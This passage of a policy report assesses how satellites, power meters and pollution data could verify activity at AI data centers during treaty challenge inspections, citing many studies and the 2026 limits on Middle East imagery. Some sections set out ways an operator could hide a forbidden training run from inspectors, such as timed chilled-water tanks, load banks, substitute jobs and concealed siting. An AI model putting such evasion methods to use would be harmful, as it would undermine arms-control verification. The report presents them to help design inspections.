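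HotSat-2 is also better suited to comparing temperatures than to measuring them exactly. Its sensor works in the mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometres (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). Satellites that take precise sea temperatures compare two longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapor in the air. Mid-wave images also pick up sunlight reflected from roofs, so midnight passes should be easier to interpret than noon ones.

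### Testing the vendor's claims

SatVu, the satellite's owner, makes larger claims. In December 2025, it released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution, and said the image showed which parts were active and which were dormant (SatVu, 2025). The pattern of warm and cold equipment may well show that, but SatVu called the image near-real-time without giving its date. The image must have come from an earlier sensor, since HotSat-2 had not yet launched. SatVu also gave no figures for the mine's electricity use, so outsiders can't check its interpretation.

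SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents HotSat-2's first images, which show two oil refineries and a gas plant but no data center. The satellite photographed one of the refineries, in Cuba, on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. The announcement independently supports a claim that the plant was running. The company said the Gorgon gas plant in Australia was running at "50% operational capacity", but it published no method, margin of error or production figure for that night. The evidence so far supports using HotSat-2's images to tell whether a plant is running, and perhaps whether it is more or less active, but not to estimate the percentage of capacity in use.

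HotSat-2 can't image every site daily, and cloud can block its view when it does pass. SatVu nevertheless says the satellite provides images often and reliably enough for customers to act on, and that thermal data can give a "definitive answer" about 24-hour activity cycles. Garrett reports in *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* that the Multispectral Thermal Imager, an earlier American research satellite, observed five nuclear power plants for about two years and collected 10 to 33 high-quality, clear-sky images, or at best one every three weeks. A customer with an urgent order might have obtained more. But Garrett concluded that neither aircraft nor satellites could feasibly collect thermal images of a plant continuously, and proposed filling the gaps with computer simulations. Those are useful for studying warm water in a lake, but they would not show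 an inspector whether somebody had switched off a hall during the night.

### Cooling capacity and current use

Ordinary photographs of cooling equipment can show how much computing a site could support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. They compare these with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Then they calculate:

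IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also has to remove. Total facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others.

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which by a standard conversion implies almost exactly the same capacity. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from the number of chips, its results were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the researchers had tuned it on the same data. After further analysis, they estimate an 80 per cent chance that a result is within a factor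 of 1.4 of the truth, so an estimate of 100 MW would usually mean between 71 and 140 MW. Judging by product specifications, the error could reach a factor of two.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

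Even a correct figure for cooling capacity gives only an upper limit on computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each finished building at 79 MW, about three-eighths of the cooling capacity in the example above, so an estimate of computing based on the towers alone would be far too high. The gap may reflect spare towers or equipment sized for the hottest days.

The same page shows how analysts usually decide that a building is running. Epoch AI listed the first building as operational because its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked complete for five. It estimated that the third would open on 30 June 2026 because an image from mid-May showed little construction left to do. These are sensible guesses about a new building, but neither would change if Google turned off every server the next day. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images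 from drones to find out when a site is operating, but a requesting state couldn't fly drones over foreign territory without permission.

### Estimates checked against known power

The most accurate published estimate comes from sensors beside the equipment. Rao, Greulich and colleagues report it in *Reactor Power Level Estimation by Fusing Multi-Modal Sensor Measurements*, a study of an 85-megawatt research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. On one day in November 2018, operators raised and lowered the reactor's power in steps while infrared cameras filmed the cooling pipes and pumps. Other instruments recorded the sound of the fans and the current in power lines. The temperature difference between the hot and cold pipes gave the reactor's power with an error of 5.1 per cent. Combining all the sensors cut the error to 3.47 per cent.

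Rao and colleagues trained their software on readings from known power levels and tested it on other readings from the same few hours. Those readings resemble one another closely, so the error would probably be larger in another season or at another plant. A requesting state would lack both the known power levels and the view of the pipes. The result is more relevant to sensors that a treaty might allow inside a fence than to satellites.

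*Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) comes closer to addressing what happens when a site shuts down. Researchers on the ground filmed the vapor plumes from two very large cooling towers at a nuclear power plant in Georgia. As one reactor shut down, infrared images clearly showed its plume cooling by about as much as the researchers' energy calculations predicted. Their simulations did worse with small plumes and gusty wind. Their estimates of plume volume from ordinary video were typically 20 to 30 per cent larger than the simulated volumes, and one was twice as large.

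Water vapor plumes can also be visible in ordinary satellite images, and *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* (2024) used them with machine learning to estimate power plant emissions. An AI data center with dry coolers produces no such plume, while one with cooling towers may produce a large plume on a cold, damp morning and none that afternoon at the same load.

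Aleman and Garrett tested their tower software at Savannah River, on fan-driven towers much more like a data center's. For one tower cell with its fan on, the software overestimated the average cooling of the water by 23 per cent (3.9 °C against a measured 3.2 °C), and individual estimates were typically off by 1.2 °C. With the fan off, the newer version's average was much closer, at 0.73 °C against a measured 0.81 °C, but its typical error of 0.72 °C was nearly as large as the cooling itself. The tests also left out the hardest step, working from an image, because the software started from measurements taken at the tower.

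Measurements at cooling lakes give a sense of how much weather interferes with estimating heat loss from thermal images. In *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues tested whether the fine pattern of warm and cool patches on a lake shows how fast it is losing heat. They took more than a thousand images from a six-metre mast on a boat. At one lake, the pattern explained 34 per cent of the variation in heat loss before they corrected for wind speed and 79 per cent afterwards. They had fitted the correction to that same lake, and when they applied it to a second one, the pattern explained 59 per cent.

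None of these studies estimated a data center's power from overhead. Together they make it plausible that an analyst could notice a large drop in heat output, but they give no basis for claiming that a satellite could measure a 10 per cent drop.

### How quickly the heat fades

Servers can cut their power use almost at once, but the water and metal in the cooling system take time to lose their heat. Suppose a site with dry coolers rejects 100 MW, its pipes hold 1,000 tonnes of water, and that water is 15 °C warmer than the outside air. If the operator stops every computer and leaves the fans running, the excess temperature falls as

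15 × exp(−t/τ)

where t is the time since the shutdown and τ is the time the excess takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. Here τ is the heat capacity of the water (4.2 gigajoules per degree) divided by the heat lost per degree of excess (6.7 MW), or about ten and a half minutes. After half an hour, the coolers would be less than 1 °C warmer than the air. If the operator turned the fans off too, and the heat loss per degree fell to a tenth, the same decline would take nearly five hours.

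This delay is short compared with the usual gap between thermal images, so it would rarely hide a shutdown that lasted until the inspectors arrived. It does help filter out ordinary interruptions, because the water barely cools if a job restarts within a few minutes. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. An image of a whole hall gone cold therefore points to a longer stop, although the cause could still be maintenance.

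Some sites chill water when electricity is cheap and store it in tanks. After the computers stop, an operator could keep its chillers warm for a while by using them to cool a tank. Cooling a 10,000-cubic-metre tank by 8 °C would provide about 93 megawatt-hours of heat, enough to make a 100-megawatt plant look busy for just under an hour. Covering two whole days would take about 52 such tanks. But an operator that knew when the satellite would pass might need only half an hour of heat around noon and another half-hour around midnight.

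### Different loads can look the same

Control systems weaken the link between temperature and load. The Oak Ridge reactor's cooling system adjusted its pumps and fans to return water at a fixed temperature, and one pump became less active as the reactor's power rose. The readings became useful only when Rao and colleagues combined them across the equipment. A data center can likewise slow its fans when its load falls, so the coils stay nearly as warm while less air passes over them. If it turns off whole chillers instead, a sharp thermal image may show the cold units.

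A single image can also catch equipment in an unrepresentative state. *The Urban Observatory* (2019) describes infrared cameras that recorded individual building vents switching on and off across a city's skyline. An hour of filming can show how often a vent runs, but an analyst with an image from one satellite pass can't tell whether a chiller is between cycles or idle because the computers it cools have stopped. The analyst would again need a baseline from nights with similar weather.

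Thermal images would barely show the removal of a small share of a site's accelerators. The 10,000 accelerators that an operator might truck away fill about 139 racks, which produce about 14 MW of heat at 100 kW each. If they were the only computers at the site, removing them would leave the whole cooling plant cold. At a site with 200,000 similar accelerators, they would account for 5 per cent of the IT load. Even if the fans kept a constant speed, removing them would lower the coolers' excess temperature by only about 0.75 °C, from 15 °C to 14.25 °C, and a light breeze could cause the same drop.

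An operator can replace a forbidden job with a permitted one that uses the same power, and the data center will give off the same heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says it is probably difficult to identify what chips are doing from their power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors. Heat is harder still to interpret because it reflects power consumption with a delay and in less detail. The operator could also replace servers that have already been removed with load banks, the large electric heaters that engineers routinely use to test new cooling systems.

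The most useful observation to give inspectors would be that one hall went cold soon after notification while its neighbors stayed warm, particularly if a long baseline showed nothing similar. The operator would then have to explain the interruption, and inspectors could check the explanation against the hall's records. Steady heat throughout the period deserves much less weight as evidence of innocence, because a competent violator would try to keep the heat steady.

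### Hidden cooling

Some data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outdoors. According to Epoch AI, a standard Amazon hall of this kind can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. The heat leaves through openings that an overhead camera may miss. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as racks get denser. Heat can also leave through buried pipes, as it does where a data center sells its heat to a town.

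An operator who puts the computers underground still has to get rid of their heat. A steady 100 MW would warm a million cubic metres of rock by roughly 4 °C a day even if the heat spread evenly, which it wouldn't, so the site would need vents, cooling towers or a supply of cold water. A river would hide the heat better. 100 MW would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second by only about 0.24 °C once the water had mixed.

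Heat is even harder to detect when it is released into the sea. Teague and colleagues examined a hypothetical underwater site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, using 150 to 200 MW at a depth of about 35 metres. In their most easily detected case at sea, with a current of 0.17 metres a second, the surface would warm by no more than 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually much faster, which would reduce the warming further. In a calm lake, the surface could warm by 0.7 °C, or by 2.4 °C in summer when the heat stays in the upper layer. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometres from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant produces about 5,900 MW and discharges the warm water at the surface.

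Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites an unlikely way to cheat, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They think building underground would be easier for a state, and disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building easier still. A challenge inspection begins with a named address, so by then the disguise has at least partly failed. The operator could still benefit from sharing a cooling plant with a real factory, because the factory's heat would partly mask any drop in heat from the computers.

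## What do power signatures show about an AI data center's activity?

A data center's power use changes within milliseconds of its workload, well before the cooling plant shows any difference. But the site can draw power from more than one place:

site power = grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge

Most sensors measure only one of these terms. If the grid supply falls by 70 MW, the computers may have stopped, or the operator may have started its own turbines. What observers can measure depends mainly on how close they can get to the site.

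| Access needed | Signature | How soon a change shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite overhead | Heat from turbine stacks | Minutes, if a satellite is passing | Grid power, and how hard each turbine runs |
| A satellite overhead | Heat from transformers | Hours | Power generated on site |
| A satellite overhead | Nitrogen dioxide in the air | Two weeks or more | Turbines with good pollution controls |
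| A sensor near the site | Magnetic fields and disturbances on the grid | Under a second | Power generated on site |
| The utility's cooperation | Meter readings | Seconds to 15 minutes | Power generated on site |

### Hot stacks and warm transformers

A gas turbine is essentially a jet engine that drives a generator, and its exhaust is several hundred degrees. In ordinary satellite images, the exhaust stacks look like circles next to square air filters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study of Colossus. An analyst can therefore count the turbines in a photograph and use a thermal image to see which are running.

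Thermal satellites can monitor turbines much more easily than cooling equipment. At a wavelength of 4 micrometres, which HotSat-2's sensor covers, a surface at 475 °C emits about 1,300 times as much radiation as ground at 27 °C. Even if the hot opening of a stack filled only 1 per cent of a pixel, it would emit more radiation than the rest of the pixel. Plants that reuse their exhaust heat to make steam have much cooler stacks, so they would be harder to monitor.

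A hot stack doesn't show how much electricity its turbine is producing, because the exhaust is still very hot at half load. If the site also has a grid connection, the operator can switch off every turbine and keep all the computers running.

Substations are the best target for estimating grid power from above. Memphis's utility disclosed that one substation at Colossus could supply 8 MW and another about 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a third could also supply about 150 MW because it looked the same size as the larger one, and this estimate matched the utility's plans. Substation capacity shows the most power the site could draw from the grid, but not how much it is using.

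Transformers warm up as they carry more power, though slowly. Suppose one carrying 100 MW loses 300 kW as heat in its windings and a constant 50 kW in its core. If the load drops to 30 MW, the winding losses fall to 27 kW, because they vary with the square of the current, and the total falls from 350 to 77 kW. Oil that was 50 °C warmer than the air would eventually settle at about 11 °C warmer, but a large transformer holds so much oil that this takes hours. With a typical time constant of three hours, the oil would still be 39 °C warmer than the air after one hour and 16 °C warmer after six. A satellite image taken soon after a shutdown could fail to show the change.

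### The Memphis turbines

xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened Colossus in June 2024. The aerial photographs that showed 35 gas turbines there date from 31 March 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 MW and said that the company had applied for permits for fewer.

The Federation of American Scientists dates the permits to 2024, which is probably wrong. Gas Outlook reports that xAI didn't apply until January 2025, months after the site opened, and then only for 15 turbines that it described as permanent. In May 2025, *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that the company had no Clean Air Act permits. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), xAI's consultant argued that the company didn't need any for the 35 turbines because temporary sources could stay for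 up to 364 days.

The photographs did not show how many turbines were running. Local officials said 15 were, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). In April the group flew a photographer over the site with a handheld thermal camera, a method that Floodlight's *Inside the reporting* describes. The images showed 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat, according to Gas Outlook. At an average of 12 MW per turbine, the higher count raised the maximum power the site could have been generating for itself from about 180 MW to about 400 MW.

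The group was campaigning against the turbines, but it released the images, so others could check the count. The images from the flight disproved the claim that only 15 turbines were running, but they couldn't show how many had run the week before.

Thermal images from 1 July showed that the number of turbines at the site had fallen to 24, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. Oil & Gas Watch reports that after the group threatened to sue, xAI removed all but 15 and got a permit for those.

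Reporters have since used thermal drones at two other AI sites. In Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line from Memphis, xAI built a separate gas plant for a second data center, Colossus 2. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the combined capacity of the first 27 turbines there at nearly 500 MW. Drone footage from late January 2026, published in Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*, showed xAI running some of them without permits. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* puts the number at more than a dozen, so the plant's total capacity would have been a poor estimate of its output that day.

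The other site was Stargate, in Abilene, Texas, then still under construction. PBS's *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See* found only one of its 10 turbines running. The reporter in the film concluded from the strong heat that this turbine was running "full tilt", but a thermal image can't establish that. He launched the drones at both sites from neighbours' land, whereas a requesting state would usually need a satellite to repeat these counts.

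### Nitrogen dioxide from space

Gas turbines also produce nitrogen oxides. One of these, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs sunlight at particular wavelengths, so a satellite can estimate how much of it is in the air below. TEMPO, a NASA instrument in geostationary orbit, does this over North America every daylight hour. Each of its readings covers an area of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, too large to separate neighbouring sources in one image.

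The satellite evidence for the first Memphis site is weak. At the request of TIME magazine, University of Tennessee researchers compared satellite data from before and after June 2024. *Inside Memphis' Battle Against Elon Musk’s xAI Data Center* (Chow, 2025) reports that nitrogen dioxide rose by an average of 3 per cent in the area, while the peak next to the site rose by 79 per cent. Weather or traffic could plausibly explain a 3 per cent rise. The 79 per cent rise is more striking, but a peak depends on a few extreme readings.

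Two studies of the Southaven plant are much stronger. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, rotated two weeks of hourly TEMPO readings so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged them, and subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines came. They then estimated the plant's emission rate as

Q = 1.38 × U × ∫ΔΩ dy

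where U is the wind speed and ΔΩ is the extra nitrogen dioxide above each square metre. The integral adds this up across the plume, and 1.38 converts nitrogen dioxide into total nitrogen oxides. At seven power plants with monitors in their stacks, the method gave figures that were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers scaled up their Southaven results to match. They first detected a plume in December 2025, at 530 kg an hour, give or take 220. After February 2026 the rate averaged 870, give or take 165.

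Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with air 10 to 20 kilometres away, and each hour in 2026 with the same hour and date in the two previous years. From April to July, the difference between the two areas grew by an amount equal to 49 per cent of the earlier level in the inner area. A second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, showed the same pattern, and no other location among 656 in US urban areas had changed so abnormally. The increase followed the wind and grew as xAI added turbines. Two ordinary power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase.

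Together the studies leave little doubt that satellites detected the turbines, but their estimates of the pollution differ. Qiang and colleagues used the turbine types and operating hours to estimate an average of 216 kg an hour, a quarter of the other study's figure. Gas deliveries to the site imply 181 to 309 kg an hour in late summer, which supports the lower estimate. The gap between the studies is too large for an analyst to convert the pollution into megawatts with any confidence.

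Pollution controls could also hide a plant entirely. Some turbines have selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the Southaven turbines emit about 0.46 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour without this equipment and 0.04 kg with it. They put the smallest detectable source at about 100 kg an hour, given months of data. By these figures, turbines would have to supply about 220 MW to be detectable without the equipment and about 2,500 MW with it. The permit for the permanent plant at Southaven would allow only about 47 kg an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect.

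Nitrogen dioxide measurements can't track a site's activity over two days, so they can't show what the operator did after notification. A complete 48-hour shutdown would lower a two-week average of 870 kg an hour by a seventh, or 124 kg an hour, which is less than the random error of about 213 kg an hour in a single two-week estimate. The measurements could still show a requesting state that a suspected site has a large power plant of its own, and roughly when the plant started up.

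### Why training makes power swing

In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data. They then exchange results, wait until all have finished, and start the next round together. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) reports that the processing phase typically takes 55 to 80 per cent of each round. Because the chips all wait at the same time, their power use falls together.

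*EasyRider* (2026), which includes a power trace from a commercial rack, describes an almost instant drop of 80 per cent in an Nvidia H100 chip's power when it stops to communicate. A training load of 35 MW could therefore fall to 7 MW and return to 35 in every cycle. If the chips compute for 70 per cent of the time, the average is

0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 7 = 26.6 MW

A meter that records only averages would show a steady 26.6 MW, hiding the power swing. A site that answers users' questions handles many separate requests, so its fluctuations should cancel out much more than those of a training run. The swing is therefore a possible sign of training, but a permitted training run would produce the same swing as a forbidden one.

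These swings reach the grid at some sites. Grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations of about one cycle a second, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. Slower swings can occur when all the chips wait for the system to save its progress. But *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes a lack of real-world data on the fluctuations and uses representative profiles instead. A requesting state would therefore have few published examples to compare with a suspicious reading.

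Smoothing equipment can remove the pattern with very little energy storage. If the 35 MW load goes through one cycle a second, a battery or capacitor would need to store and release only about 1.6 kWh per cycle to hold the power drawn from the grid at its average. *EasyRider* proposes batteries and electrical filters in every rack, which would spread each change over 30 seconds or more. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes storage for the site as a whole. The recorded oscillations suggest that some sites lacked effective smoothing. But grid operators have good reasons to demand it, so the pattern may become rarer even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

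Smoothing equipment would not hide a long shutdown, because it spreads a drop in power over only half a minute before the grid supply settles at the lower level. To keep drawing 70 MW more than the site needs for 47 hours, an operator would have to store or waste about 3,300 megawatt-hours. Load banks or an innocuous computing job could use that much energy, but a rack's batteries could not store it.

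### Sensors near the site

The magnetic field under an overhead power line is proportional to the current, so a small sensor there would immediately register a 70 per cent fall in a site's grid supply. Sensors can also pick up the sound and vibration of cooling equipment. Placing sensors within range in a hostile state requires either an agreement or a covert operation.

An observer can measure the grid's frequency from any wall socket connected to it, perhaps in an embassy, but this would rarely show what one data center is doing. On a very large grid, a change of 2,400 MW might shift the frequency by 0.1 Hz. A 70 MW fall in the data center's demand would then shift it by about 0.003 Hz, as would any other event of that size anywhere on the grid. Voltage disturbances are more local, so they are better evidence about one site, but the observer needs a connection close by to measure them.

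### What the utility's meters can show

Electricity companies already have the best data. Billing meters often record 15-minute averages, and substations can report power every second. Readings taken every second are frequent enough to time a shutdown precisely, but too infrequent to trace a swing that repeats every second.

Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, propose a way to find one training run spread over several data centers. Their software removes slow trends from the readings at each substation and measures how closely the remaining fluctuations match. If *N* substations all have the same average correlation ρ with one another, their index is

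SI = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The index is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.87 for three sites with a correlation of 0.8. It could be useful if an operator divided a forbidden run among several sites to keep each one below a treaty limit. But the researchers tested the method only on a simulated grid. They also looked for episodes lasting 10 to 30 seconds and treated communication as a surge in power, whereas the rack measurements show a drop. The index would detect either a surge or a drop, provided that power use at the sites changed together and nothing had smoothed out the changes.

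Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a hidden AI site can be before power data stops revealing it. They calculate that 10,000 H100 chips draw about 10 MW around the clock. A utility could see a load that large, and such a steady load is unusual because most commercial buildings use far less power at night. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw large amounts of power continuously. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 of them, some drawing up to 500 MW. A 1 MW site could be mistaken for a hotel or a cold store, and a 100 kW site would not stand out among millions of ordinary customers.

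They also point out that metering needs the utility's cooperation, and that an operator can defeat it by generating its own power. They therefore consider it useful mainly when combined with images. For example, a building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 MW deserves a closer look.

Readings taken many times a second might narrow the list further, because a training site's load is flat only on average. Unlike AI training, cryptocurrency mining doesn't require all the machines to pause together every second. But some heavy industry also produces sharp swings. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas grid official who compared AI data centers to steel mills, with their "very fast, very large ramps".

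In a challenge inspection, the requesting state has already named the site, so the utility only needs to report whether and when that customer's load changed, rather than pick the site out from hundreds of similar customers. But the utility is in the inspected state, which may own it or be able to give it orders. Unless a treaty obliges the inspected state to share meter data, the requesting state may never see the readings. If it does see them, it would want some way to check that nobody had altered them.

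### A fall from 100 MW to 30 MW

Suppose the meters do become available and show that a site drawing a steady 100 MW fell to 30 MW one hour after notification. The 100 MW has to be a measured load, not the site's rated capacity. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) assumes that large American sites draw between 48 and 70 per cent of capacity on average, so a site rated at 100 MW might draw 58 MW on a normal day.

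A reading of 30 MW is roughly what this site would draw with every computer switched on but idle. If total power is 1.3 times the IT load, the computers used 77 MW at full load, and cooling and other overhead used 23 MW. Idle computers drawing a fifth of full power would use 15 MW. Overhead would be lower than at full load, so the total should be between 15 and 38 MW. The reading is therefore no reason to think that any equipment has been removed.

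The speed of the fall in power also helps identify its cause. At about 130 kW a rack including overhead, staff would have to disconnect some 540 racks to cut power by 70 MW. Ten teams that each took two hours a rack would need more than four days. If the power fell within seconds, the cause was probably a command or an electrical fault. Staff might have shut the computers down in order to remove them later.

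A fall in power just after notification could be a coincidence, but that is fairly unlikely. If falls this large happen at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of one starting within two hours of notification is about 0.3 per cent, and within 48 hours about 6 per cent. It would therefore be reasonable to suspect that notification prompted the fall, but not to conclude that the operator was hiding something, because an honest operator might stop work to preserve evidence or protect a customer's secrets.

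| Possible explanation | Innocent or guilty | Observation that would help separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| A training job crashed | Innocent | Error logs, and a restart soon after the repair |
| Planned maintenance | Innocent | Work orders from before notification, and contractors on site |
| A cooling failure | Innocent | Temperature alarms before the fall, and damaged equipment |
| A disturbance on the grid | Innocent | Neighbouring sites dropped in the same second |
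| The utility asked customers to save power | Innocent | The utility's message, and similar cuts by other customers |
| The operator switched to its own generators | Either | Turbine or generator stacks became hot, while the cooling plant stayed warm |
| The operator stopped work to preserve evidence | Innocent | A written order, with job records and saved files intact |
| The operator halted a forbidden run | Guilty | Missing or altered job records, or a saved model that breaks the rules |
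| The operator moved the job elsewhere | Guilty | Another site's power rose soon afterwards, with heavy network traffic between them |
| Staff were preparing to remove chips | Guilty | Halls stayed off, trucks came to the docks, and inspectors found empty slots |

A grid disturbance can cause a much larger drop than this. In July 2024, about 1.5 GW of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds, according to *From Barrier to Bridge*. When a site switches to batteries and diesel generators, its grid draw can fall to almost zero while its computers keep running. A thermal satellite image would reveal the hot generators if the satellite passed over while they were running.

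The hardest explanations to tell apart are a forbidden run that the operator halted and a permitted run that it stopped to preserve evidence, because both would produce the same power trace, idle computers and cooler chillers. Inspectors would have to compare the site's job records with the meter readings hour by hour, starting well before notification. An operator that had invented a permitted job to hide a forbidden one would have to make its false records match a power history that it might not control.

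## How should inspectors obtain and weigh the evidence?

A satellite image helps inspectors only if it arrives while they are still at the site and they can trust its stated time and location. An inspectorate (the organisation that employs the inspectors, such as the IAEA or the OPCW) can ask governments for images or buy them from companies. Governments often prefer to keep their images secret, and some companies stopped selling theirs during the 2026 war with Iran.

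### From the satellite to the inspection team

Suppose the requesting state's own satellite photographs trucks at a loading dock ten hours after notification. The satellite sends the image to a ground station, an analyst identifies the trucks, and an official decides whether to release the image. If the official releases it, the inspectorate's analysts check it and forward it to the team, which may still be on a plane. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors communicate with their headquarters throughout their stay. The requesting state may also send an observer, unless the inspected state refuses. The observer can keep in touch with the requesting state's embassy and make recommendations to the team, so late information could also reach the team that way.

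Deciding whether to release an image is probably the slowest step. An image can reveal how good the camera is and when the satellite passes. India used what it learned from American images in 1995 to hide its next nuclear test preparations. A picture of an obscure building may also suggest that an informant told the government where to look. A message giving only a location reveals much less, which may be why Washington could alert the inspectors in Iraq within hours in 1991.

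A government can also share a less revealing version of a satellite image. American analysts in the Cold War turned satellite images into perspective drawings and hand-built models (Pabian, 2015, *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*). They did this to help officials understand the images, but a drawing also hides the quality of the camera. Inspectors can't check a drawing, so it would be better to tell the inspectorate where to look and let it order a commercial image of the same place. That would work for a row of trailers that stays at a dock overnight, but not for a truck that leaves before the satellite's next pass.

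One advantage of commercial images is that the inspected state can buy and examine them too. Using a government's intelligence images is more awkward, as the IAEA found in February 1993, when the United States showed its Board of Governors satellite images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea objected to the use of another country's intelligence, refused access, and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

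In 2001 the IAEA set up its own imagery unit, which compares commercial satellite images with public information and material from third parties. Its analysts use the images to plan inspections, check states' declarations and look for undeclared activity. The OPCW publishes less about how it obtains imagery. Its investigators in Syria have used satellite images alongside witness statements, samples and the remains of munitions, but they were reconstructing past attacks, not trying to reach a site within two days. An AI inspectorate would do better to copy the IAEA and keep a permanent unit, whose analysts could learn what a site normally looks like before anyone demanded an inspection.

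Even trained analysts can misinterpret a genuine picture. Pabian lists a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was a cotton mill, and a round foundation in Iran that suggested a reactor but belonged to a hotel. Authenticating the images would not have corrected either mistake.

### What companies withheld during the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Planet released images of the damage the next day. In early March, SpaceWar reported that Planet was delaying new images of the Gulf states, but not of Iran, by 96 hours. A week later, Planet lengthened the delay to two weeks and expanded the area to include all of Iran, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but no government had required the change. Vantor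 restricted who could order new images or buy old ones of parts of the region, and also said this was its own decision.

In early April Planet said it would withhold images of Iran and much of the surrounding region until the conflict ended, this time at the US government's request. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that the restriction covered all images collected since 9 March, with exceptions made case by case. Planet told customers that the government had asked every commercial provider to do the same, while Vantor said the government had not contacted it directly, according to Asia Today's *민간 위성도 통제…플래닛 랩스, 美 정부 요청에 이란 관련 영상 공개 중단*. Both statements could be true if the request reached Vantor indirectly. The Pentagon declined to comment.

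The restriction on Iran lasted nearly four months. In early July, Planet released about 250,000 images of 800 places there, according to Segye Ilbo's *이란, 美공습에 군사·핵시설 수십곳 잿더미…위성사진 포착*, which relays a BBC report. Images of Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza remained restricted. In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), summarising an opinion piece in the New York Times, said Planet had partially restored access to its Middle East images.

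The United States also asked the European Union on 26 May to delay images of part of the Gulf of Oman from its public Sentinel satellites by 24 hours, and the Council of the EU agreed on 13 July, according to the Council's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone* reports that the EU declared the decision void about two weeks later. But the investigative group Bellingcat compared when Sentinel images were taken and published, and found extra delays of about 24 hours over Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank since 28 March. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 5 November that it was restricting some images, without saying where or until when.

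Delays of this length would seriously weaken a challenge inspection. Under the Convention's slowest timetable, inspectors enter the site 120 hours after notification and can then stay for 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more. An image taken at hour 10 and delayed by 96 hours would arrive at hour 106. It could still help the team decide where to search, but it would be too late to stop a truck leaving the site. With a two-week delay, the image would arrive after the inspectors had left. Planet might have made an exception for an inspectorate, but the inspectorate would have had to ask and wait.

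The restrictions also covered older pictures, which an inspectorate needs for its baseline. The inspectorate should buy and store images of important sites as satellites take them, because they may no longer be on sale when a dispute begins.

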